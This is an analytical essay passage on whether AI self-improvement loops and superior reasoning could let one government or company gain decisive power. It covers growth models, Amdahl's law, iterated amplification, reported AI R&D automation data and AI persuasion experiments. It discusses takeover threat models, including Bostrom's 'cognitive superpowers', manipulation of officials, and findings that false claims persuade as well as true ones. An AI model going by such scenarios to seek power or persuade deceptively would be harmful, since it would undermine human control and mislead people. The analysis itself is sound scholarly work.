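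Doug Engelbart, who proposed using better reasoning tools to build better ones, doesn't seem to have wanted to keep the benefits to himself. The Doug Engelbart Institute divides an organisation's work into three levels: its core work (A), improving that work (B), and improving how it improves (C). It recommends that organisations pool their C work, since most of it is generic, and compete on A and B.

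### A firm called UberTool

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson invited his blog readers to imagine a firm called UberTool. It would develop tools that helped improve one another, and repeat this cycle so fast that it could more or less take over the world. Hanson asked when such a plan would be reasonable.

Hanson thought that Engelbart had come closer to it than anyone else. Engelbart knew in some detail what computer tools would look like, long before others did, and he had a skilled team. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing, email and a forerunner of the web. But as Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* (2008), the team didn't come close to displacing anybody, as it should have if a head start in a powerful, general technology were enough. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his staff dispersed. The tools didn't even seem to have made the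 team radically more productive at improving them.

Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tool. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. A small team can copy the idea of a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but it can't easily reproduce forty years of small improvements made in response to users' complaints.

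Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that a single machine might succeed where UberTool would fail, argued instead that Engelbart's gains did little to speed up further gains. He compared them to the gains from running an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, on its own code. The compiler may become 50 per cent faster, but it doesn't become any better at optimising, so running it on itself again achieves nothing.

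Yudkowsky argued that most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a word processor doesn't help with. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would turn out to be 2 per cent. Engelbart's laboratory was also tiny compared with the industry around it. If a firm makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its total progress by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the engineering.

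He suggested testing for a strong loop by changing the tools and seeing how much the pace of improvement changes. He guessed that if the chipmaker Intel had to use ten-year-old computers, the time it took to double the number of transistors on a chip would go from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen. A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, saying that the time it took to design a chip depended closely on computing power because the engineers had to simulate so much, although many of the physical experiments in manufacturing would go no faster with more computing power. So the loop may have been strong in design and weak in manufacturing, and its overall strength is hard to judge from outside.

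Yudkowsky's explanation seems to fit AI better than Hanson's. Engelbart's software couldn't suggest an experiment or find the flaw in an argument. AI systems can now do both, so they can do some of the work his tools left to people. Progress still requires the thousands of small insights Hanson describes, but AI can supply many of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes most AI progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude models produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

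AI can't supply all of them, though. Someone still has to find out how lawyers or soldiers use a tool and where it fails, which is easiest when many of them use it. If this matters as much as Hanson thought, a modern UberTool would look more like a company with millions of customers than a secret laboratory.

### How strong the loop has to be

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to state the disagreement in numbers. He starts from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of only 1.0006, but its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky used the reactor only as an illustration, to separate three positions on what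 happens when an AI invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent: the returns soon run out, they sustain roughly the familiar kind of growth, or they are so large that the AI far surpasses everyone else.

A simple growth equation does the same job for a technology that improves continuously:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the level of the technology and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. The constant c covers everything that stays fixed, such as the number of researchers and computers. The exponent p is the strength of the loop. When A doubles, the speed of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^p, and each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

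| p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

When p is below 1, the technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest at a fixed rate. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises without any further help, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time (about 3.4 years in the last row). No real technology can do that, so the equation must become inaccurate before then, but the technology could improve a great deal first.

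*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls growth of the last kind a self-sustaining acceleration. It reports that the exponent has been well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which kept growing steadily only because they put more and more effort into research. Ideas become harder to find, and each new one has to make up for that before it can speed anything up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can still accelerate in calendar time under these conditions if enough people join in and can build on one another's results.

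AI often improves in rounds, such as successive models, and the total improvement depends on whether the gains shrink from round to round. Ten rounds of 30 per cent multiply output by about 14 (1.3 to the tenth power). If the gains start at 30 per cent and halve each round, output levels off near 1.7 times its original level, and almost all of the rise comes in the first four rounds. Yudkowsky's example of a weak loop, in which a 50 per cent gain leads to gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, ends at nearly the same level.

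The two 30 per cent cases are identical after the first round, and after the second their totals are 1.69 and 1.50. Those totals would be very hard to tell apart with existing measures of research productivity. An observer would need to see several rounds, and by then a holder whose gains were not shrinking would already be well ahead.

The length of each round also matters. If the first round takes a year and each 30 per cent gain makes the next round 1.3 times as fast, ten rounds take about four years instead of ten. But this requires the improved tool to speed up every part of the next round, and it usually speeds up only some parts.

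### The part that stays human

If AI does 80 per cent of the work on a project ten times as fast as people did, and people still do the other 20 per cent at their old speed, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days of AI work and 20 of human work. That is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI became infinitely fast, the human work would still take 20 days, so the project could never run more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar limit already reached inside Anthropic, where the time people need to review code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it.

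Human work now takes up 20 of the 28 days in this example, so the holder has a strong incentive to reduce it. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the overall gain only from 3.6 to 4.8. Giving the AI half of the remaining human work, without making it faster, would raise the gain to 5.3. Anthropic has begun to hand over this kind of work by having Claude review every proposed change to its code before the company accepts it. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. People who want to stay in charge of the judgements therefore give up some speed, and they give up more as the AI gets faster.

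Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but the work may change. When experiments become easier to run, a team can run fifty instead of five and learn things it would otherwise never have looked for. Anthropic similarly argues that even if Claude never acquires good judgement about what to research, each researcher can spend nearly all her time deciding that and leave the rest to Claude, so she directs far more work. But if choosing a direction used to take a fifth of her time, she becomes at most five times as productive, unless AI also helps her choose.

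AI research is limited by computing power as well as by people. Researchers test new ideas by training models with them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on such experiments rather than on final training runs. A thousand brilliant automated researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Data may also run short. And some improvements help only in very large models, so a holder who discovered them all at once might have to wait years for enough chips to benefit.

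AI is also likely to be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", with bursts of acceleration that stall until AI becomes useful for the new bottleneck.

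Revenue also creates a slower feedback loop. A company with a better model earns more, buys more computers with the money and trains an even better model. This could eventually relieve the shortage of computing power, but only as fast as people can build power stations and chip factories.

### Training AI on assisted answers

The loop described so far involves engineering. In a second kind of loop, people with AI assistants answer harder questions than either could alone, and the next AI learns from their answers. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, a 2018 paper by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this method and called it iterated amplification.

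Suppose a civil servant has to estimate how long her country's fuel would last if its main port closed. Her AI assistant can't answer that reliably, but it can answer smaller questions. She asks one copy how much fuel is in storage, another how much the hospitals use, and others how much could come by rail or from the smaller ports, then combines their answers. The developers collect many examples like this and train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. The new assistant can answer the port question in one step, so she can use it as part of a larger question, such as how to ration fuel for a whole winter. The developers then train another assistant on the answers to these larger questions.

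If the first assistant can answer questions that would take an expert ten minutes, and people can combine ten answers at a time from each assistant to train the next, the second can handle questions that would take an expert 100 minutes, the third about two working days, and the fourth about a month. This assumes nothing goes wrong. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, a conclusion that needs all ten is right only 60 per cent of the time. So people have to catch most of the errors before training, or the next assistant will learn them.

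Christiano and his co-authors wanted a way to train AI on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. A person who can't assess a plan for the whole winter may be able to assess each small step in producing it, and her judgement would then shape the result at every stage. They tested the procedure only on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a short program in place of the person. The system learned to solve these problems nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers. This showed that the procedure can work when questions split neatly into parts. It remains unclear whether the important questions do, especially in strategy. A general can divide the question of how to win a war into many smaller ones, but the answer to each may depend on all the others.

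The loop produces better assistants only if people and AI together outperform the AI alone, because otherwise the new assistant has nothing better to learn from. It needs the positive synergy described earlier, which was rare in experiments on decisions. The comparison is more favourable here, though, because the person can consult many copies of the AI and spend much longer on the question than one copy would. Much of the benefit may come from that extra work rather than from the person. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way without human involvement. It searched through hundreds of positions to find a better move than its first guess, then trained itself to guess that move. In chess, however, the rules determine who won. If developers removed the person from questions about fuel or war, only another AI could check the answers, and its mistakes could build up from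 one round to the next.

### What AI now does in AI research

Most of the evidence on how far AI has entered AI research comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code by May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. When the company asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI, the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recommends larger samples and different framing for Anthropic's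 internal surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 the best result was about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed. In a less tightly defined test, a group of Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results for about $18,000, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

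Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked the models what they would have done next. Another Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with its researchers is unfair, because it picked moments when they had made a mistake. The improvement between models means more than the win over the researchers, though both depend on the judge.

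In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The index rates each kind of work from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human involvement. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached level 5. Anthropic derived the ratings from its internal records, including staff messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

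The share of the work that Claude leads has changed strikingly fast, but it doesn't measure how fast research is going. If that 26 per cent now took no time and nothing else had changed, research would be going only 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to supervise the part that it leads. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that greater participation by AI doesn't show that each improvement adds to the capacity for more. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes a stricter test, in which each system in a sequence should help to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. None of Anthropic's figures measures that directly.

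Writing much more code may not produce much more software, either. Suppose AI lets programmers write code three times as fast, but writing code is only a third of the work of releasing a program. By Amdahl's law, they would release only about 29 per cent more programs. AI may be able to speed up a larger share of the work in AI research, where experiments also give quicker feedback than customers do, but there is no reason to think AI research is exempt from this limit.

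### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI research has crossed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They assume that the efficiency of AI training algorithms and the effort put into research have both been tripling each year. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If research effort must triple again for efficiency to triple again within a year, the loop can sustain itself only if those 7 points make researchers three times as productive without extra staff or machines. Each point would therefore have to raise their productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

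The actual figure seems to have been lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers' output rose fourfold over that time, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, it rose by about 9 per cent for each point. At that rate, a 7-point rise in the index would not double the effect of the research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not accelerating by itself at present, though they think the loop is getting stronger.

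A different estimate of the annual gain in efficiency could easily change the answer. Anson Ho, one of the researchers whose estimates they list, puts it at ten times rather than three, which in the same formula would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, below the observed 9 per cent. However, the fourfold gain is probably too high, and people are only one of the inputs to research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. With a twofold gain, the observed figure would fall to about 4 per cent a point, below even the lower threshold.

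An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first 12 points had doubled researchers' output, and the last 4 had doubled it again, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the original threshold. Nobody has published data that could rule this out. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the trend, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures to replace this evidence, such as how much of a company's research spending goes on equipment rather than people. It would help a lot to run a simple experiment that gives some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, and compares their progress.

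The pace of model progress is a more indirect test of bootstrapping. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, where it previously doubled every seven. One forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, argues that Mythos Preview may mark the start of a faster trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd accepts that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. A single model is weak evidence of a new trend, and even a real acceleration could come from increased spending rather than bootstrapping. AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and the world's stock of AI chips has been more than tripling.

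The source of the acceleration may not matter to a holder's rivals. A loop below the self-sustaining threshold still multiplies the effect of the holder's spending, so a company that doubles what each researcher achieves has in effect doubled its research staff. That is a considerable advantage over a rival without AI, but a small one over a rival whose AI is nearly as good. If the loop were self-sustaining, however, a small initial lead could become a very large one.

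A lead gained this way might not become an advantage in the kind of reasoning that a would-be hegemon needs, however. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the world. Using AI to build better AI requires only the narrow ones. They think that an acceleration is most likely to begin in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, and that broader abilities might lag behind. A discovery made along the way, such as a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, could close the gap. Otherwise, a holder might have AI that designs a better successor every month but improves much more slowly at advising on alliances or trade, because it takes years to find out whether such advice was good.

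## Whether better reasoning brings more power

A government whose AI improved every month would still have to turn the AI's ideas into results that affected its rivals. The third premise is that it could, because better reasoning brings power, meaning the ability to get one's way even when others want something else.

### The case for a large effect

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have: improving AI systems, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and producing things of economic value. One of these can often make up for the lack of another. For example, a brilliant hacker can steal money that an entrepreneur would have to earn, and either can use the money to hire a persuasive lobbyist. So a holder might not need an AI that excels at all six.

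Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), applies the idea to states. He imagines one country's military controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. It could act as a "virtual Bismarck", advising on diplomacy, military strategy and the economy, and also design better drones. Amodei likens countries without such a system to mice at war with humans. He isn't confident that even nuclear weapons would protect them, because the AI might find a way to locate submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

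The comparison with mice is not clear-cut. People have been fighting mice for as long as they have stored grain, and there are still plenty of mice, so the more intelligent side can win nearly every encounter and still not defeat its opponent. States may be easier to defeat than mice in some ways, though, since there are only about 200 of them and each has a government that can surrender.

A more specific version of the case is that strategic thinking is the last important ability AI lacks. On this view, AI can already write the code and prove the theorems, and further progress depends on a system that can decide what is worth doing. Such a system would quickly find ways to improve itself, so a firm with sole use of it would probably win, and people would then have little influence over the future.

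Better reasoning seems unlikely to give its holder a decisive advantage quickly. Strategic thinking involves several abilities, such as spotting options, estimating probabilities, reading opponents and knowing when to give up, and AI will probably get better at them one at a time. Each improvement also affects only part of an organisation's results. Suppose an AI makes a firm's strategy 10 per cent better, and this makes the firm 5 per cent more effective each year than an otherwise identical rival. The firm would need about 14 years to become twice as effective, which would give the rival plenty of time to notice. A great strategist also couldn't help much with many of the narrow problems in building AI, such as how a system can keep track of a very large program.

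Good advice brings power only if somebody acts on it. Forecasting tournaments have shown for years that careful forecasters beat well-known pundits, but most governments and companies still don't use such forecasters. Many of these organisations wouldn't notice if the forecasts became 50% more accurate. This neglect limits how much power AI advice brings on average, but it could increase the advantage of the rare holder that acts on the advice, even over others with the same AI.

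### Why the cleverest people are not in charge

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many different domains, the most intelligent people alive would have to be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin might be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone thinks so, which suggests that what people usually mean by intelligence is only loosely connected with power.

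Some evidence for this comes from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly all young men. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reproduce the average scores of men who went on to various careers. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors had scored 1.2 above the mean, although the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

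The scores measure who gets to lead, not how much better reasoning would help someone who already leads. A chief executive needs confidence, contacts and stamina as well as intelligence, so a selection process that weighs all of them won't pick the cleverest candidates. She might still gain a lot from a cleverer adviser. The data also cover only the narrow range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about an AI far outside it.

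Patel thinks that intelligence matters more to groups than to individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but a country with many people like him acquired a global empire. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, makes a related point in reply to Patel: powerful people can't raise their own intelligence much, so they hire physicists. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient.

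If both are right, better reasoning should bring the most power to those who already have a lot of it. A clever outsider would be in Trevithick's position. A government already has soldiers, taxes and officials who carry out its orders, and may lack only good ideas about how to use them. The argument for a decisive advantage is mostly about governments and very large companies, so Patel's objection is weaker against them than it would be against a lone genius.

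### Long plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman argue mainly that an advantage in processing information shrinks as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules over the next few days, but their lead narrows the further ahead they forecast, and eventually nothing does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect politics and business to behave similarly, because the results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict and react to one another.

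A simple model of a chaotic system shows how quickly extra skill stops helping. Suppose a forecast has a starting error of e, which doubles every d days until it reaches E, when the forecast becomes useless. Then the forecast is useful for

d × log₂(E/e) days.

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, a forecaster who halves her starting error can predict two days further ahead. Making that error a thousand times smaller would extend her forecast by only about 20 days.

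Nobody knows how much of politics behaves like this. Some things change slowly enough to plan around. A country that starts building shipyards now will probably have more ships in ten years, whoever wins the elections in between. A strategist can also succeed without seeing far ahead. It's fairly easy to keep a broom balanced on a fingertip by watching it and moving the finger, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning in a minute. An AI that noticed changes sooner than a rival's officials did could build a large lead over several years through small corrections.

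One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman's argument requires every elaborate plan to fail, while an AI has to find only one that works. This is logically correct, but the AI's holder would have to recognise that plan before carrying it out, which is also hard in a chaotic world.

Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive, which is close to the difference between amplification and delegation. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, and the company's leaders can check whether the share rises. The chief executive follows a plan too complicated to explain, so the company must trust it for years before finding out whether the plan worked. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans would work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would agree to one. If such plans rarely succeed, a holder loses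 little by insisting on advice its leaders can understand.

However, Barak and Edelman asked whether an AI with long-term goals could defeat humanity, and they assumed that the humans would have powerful AI tools of their own, which a holder's rivals might lack. They expect AI to be excellent at engineering, hacking and parts of scientific research, and a state that alone had this help could overwhelm its neighbours with an ordinary strategy. So even if they're right about chaos, a holder could still gain power through better equipment, software and production, though brilliant long-range planning would add little.

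Barak and Edelman's argument also relied partly on the poor record of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success) outside games, and that part is now dated. Developers have since used the method to train systems that work on software and research problems for hours, though that is still far short of the years Barak and Edelman had in mind.

### Experiments, materials, law and other people

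Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that extra intelligence stops helping when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold intelligence back. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take days to grow and people take time to reply. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits stop people from using things that work. Finally, no one can change the laws of physics.

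Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen in time. Biologists might learn to do in a dish what now requires live animals, and an AI could help build the particle accelerator that supplies the missing data. He also thinks ingenuity has been scarcer than it appears. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that biologists could make discoveries of this importance at ten times the present rate if there were many more talented researchers.

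A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much to bottlenecks, because it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that one can't be bypassed. That is fair, but a holder needs to find the bypass while it still has its lead. For example, regulators may take ten years to trust a method that replaces ten-year drug trials.

These limits apply to rivals as well. Chemical reactions take just as long in a country without AI, so slow experiments don't help a follower directly, but they do shrink a lead that comes from faster thinking. Suppose a missile takes ten trials to develop, and each trial takes one month to design and five to build and carry out. A state whose AI did the design work instantly would finish in 50 months, while a rival without AI would take 60. If the AI also helped the state learn enough from each trial to need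 only four, it would finish in 20. Learning more from each trial would therefore save far more time than designing trials faster.

Law and public consent limit some holders more than others. A company needs permits, customers and willing staff, while a dictatorship can ignore many of the objections that would stop a company. Amodei's list assumes an AI that won't break laws or harm people, so a ruthless holder would face fewer limits. But other countries can refuse to trade with it, and its own officials may work slowly or overlook disobedience. Overcoming these obstacles would take a good deal of persuasion.

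### How near people are to the ceiling

Some tasks may leave little room for improvement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both, and that most of the remaining error is unavoidable. Chess is different, in their view, because it rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't need.

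*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a limit on human performance may not apply to machines. By its account, people's predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. Nobody could have known from that plateau how much improvement was still possible. Still, voters and governments often behave less consistently than proteins, which take the same shape whatever anyone predicts about them.

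The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly, since the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best people. This could mean that both have reached the ceiling, or that AI is on its way to surpassing people. Scores over the next year or two should help show which is true.

The evidence on persuasion is more of a problem for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

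The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts in opinion are in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted opinion |
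|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and showed them which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and they remained about 4 points behind the AI. No individual human persuader had a better estimated score than the AI.

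The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the debaters may have been close to the limit of what anyone can do in 54 words, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But they thought that speed would rarely matter outside tasks such as chess, and here it seems to account for most of the AI's lead. A debater who could paste in paragraphs from a well-organised file might do much better, though the experiments didn't test this.

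The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader had given them false information. A holder willing to lie would therefore have little reason to make its AI more truthful, at least until someone caught it lying.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Donating goes beyond answering a survey, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised a similar test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly, whereas their prediction concerned acts against people's own interests.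 A suitable test might measure whether an AI can get an official to hand over a password when doing so could end her career, but nobody has run such a test with real passwords. The exact prediction therefore has not been refuted, but the broader idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion looks wrong for text conversations.

It is less certain how much power this would bring. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign that wanted lasting changes would probably have to keep talking to people, and most voters won't spend 14 minutes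 arguing with a stranger unless they are paid. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, arguing that a person's greater intelligence is little help in getting a bone from a dog. Many opinions are easier to change than that, but people may be more stubborn about their money and their country.

An AI's ability to persuade may also help its supplier more than its users. If two parties in an election rent the same model, the help it gives them largely cancels out. But the company that trained it can still decide which positions it will argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give the company influence over both parties.

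### A small edge, many times over

One conversation matters very little, but an AI can have millions of them. Small advantages can add up to a great deal when their holder can use them repeatedly.

Suppose someone predicts correctly 55 per cent of the time, bets at even odds, and stakes 10 per cent of her money each time. A win multiplies her money by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, so her typical growth per bet is

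1.1^0.55 × 0.9^0.45 ≈ 1.005,

or about half a per cent. Over 10 bets that comes to 5 per cent, and luck matters much more than skill, because she has almost an even chance of ending up behind. Over 1,000 bets her money typically grows about 150-fold, and her chance of being behind falls to about 6 per cent. Someone who was right 54 per cent of the time and staked the same share would typically end with about 20 times her money. Over 1,000 bets, one extra correct prediction in every hundred makes more than a sevenfold difference.

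The size of the stakes also matters. If the first bettor staked 20 per cent of her money each time, she would typically end up slightly poorer than she started, even though her predictions were just as good. If she staked everything on each bet, she would have about one chance in 400 of having any money left after ten bets.

An advantage in reasoning compounds when there are many decisions, when gains arrive quickly enough to reinvest, and when the stakes can grow with the winnings but stay small enough that a loss is survivable. Financial markets meet these conditions better than almost anything else. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund reportedly earned about 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. At that rate, a million dollars would grow to about four trillion in 30 years.

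Nothing like that happened, because large trades move share prices just as large bets move a prediction market, so Medallion could use its edge on only a limited amount of money. Renaissance therefore kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits. Its owners became extremely rich, and some of them gave a lot of money to political campaigns, but the fund didn't take over the stock market, let alone the economy.

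Few of the decisions that determine who rules meet the conditions. A cabinet that makes ten major decisions a year would take a century to make 1,000. It may wait years for the result of each, and it often can't choose how much to risk, since a country can't invade its neighbour and risk only a tenth of its reputation. But governments also make huge numbers of smaller decisions, such as which computer to probe for weaknesses, where to send a patrol or how to schedule a factory. Better reasoning should bring them more power through these smaller decisions than through advice on whether to go to war.

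### Superior knowledge in past conflicts

The Battle of the Atlantic in the Second World War consisted largely of decisions like these. From the middle of 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read much of the German navy's radio traffic, and the British Admiralty used it to steer convoys of merchant ships around waiting submarines. New convoys sailed every week, and the Admiralty soon learned which of them had got through. But Britain suddenly lost this advantage in February 1942, when the German navy added a fourth rotor to the submarines' Enigma cipher machines. Bletchley could not read the submarines' messages for about ten months, and during much of that time German codebreakers were reading the cipher that Allied convoys used.

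Operational research, the scientific study of military operations, helped in the same campaign without any secret information. A group under the physicist Patrick Blackett found that submarines sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. If they sink four ships from any convoy they find, a convoy of 40 loses a tenth of its ships and a convoy of 80 loses only a twentieth. The larger convoy also needs less than twice the protection, because doubling the area it covers makes its edge only about 1.4 times as long. The navy could therefore save ships just by grouping them differently, and it moved to larger convoys in 1943.

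Blackett had less success with a question of strategy. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated how many German houses a bombing campaign could destroy. Blackett thought the estimate was about six times too high, and Henry Tizard, another scientist who advised the government, thought it about five times too high. The government went ahead anyway. Unlike the convoy question, which had a quick and measurable answer, the bombing question involved the future of the air force and the reputations of powerful men.

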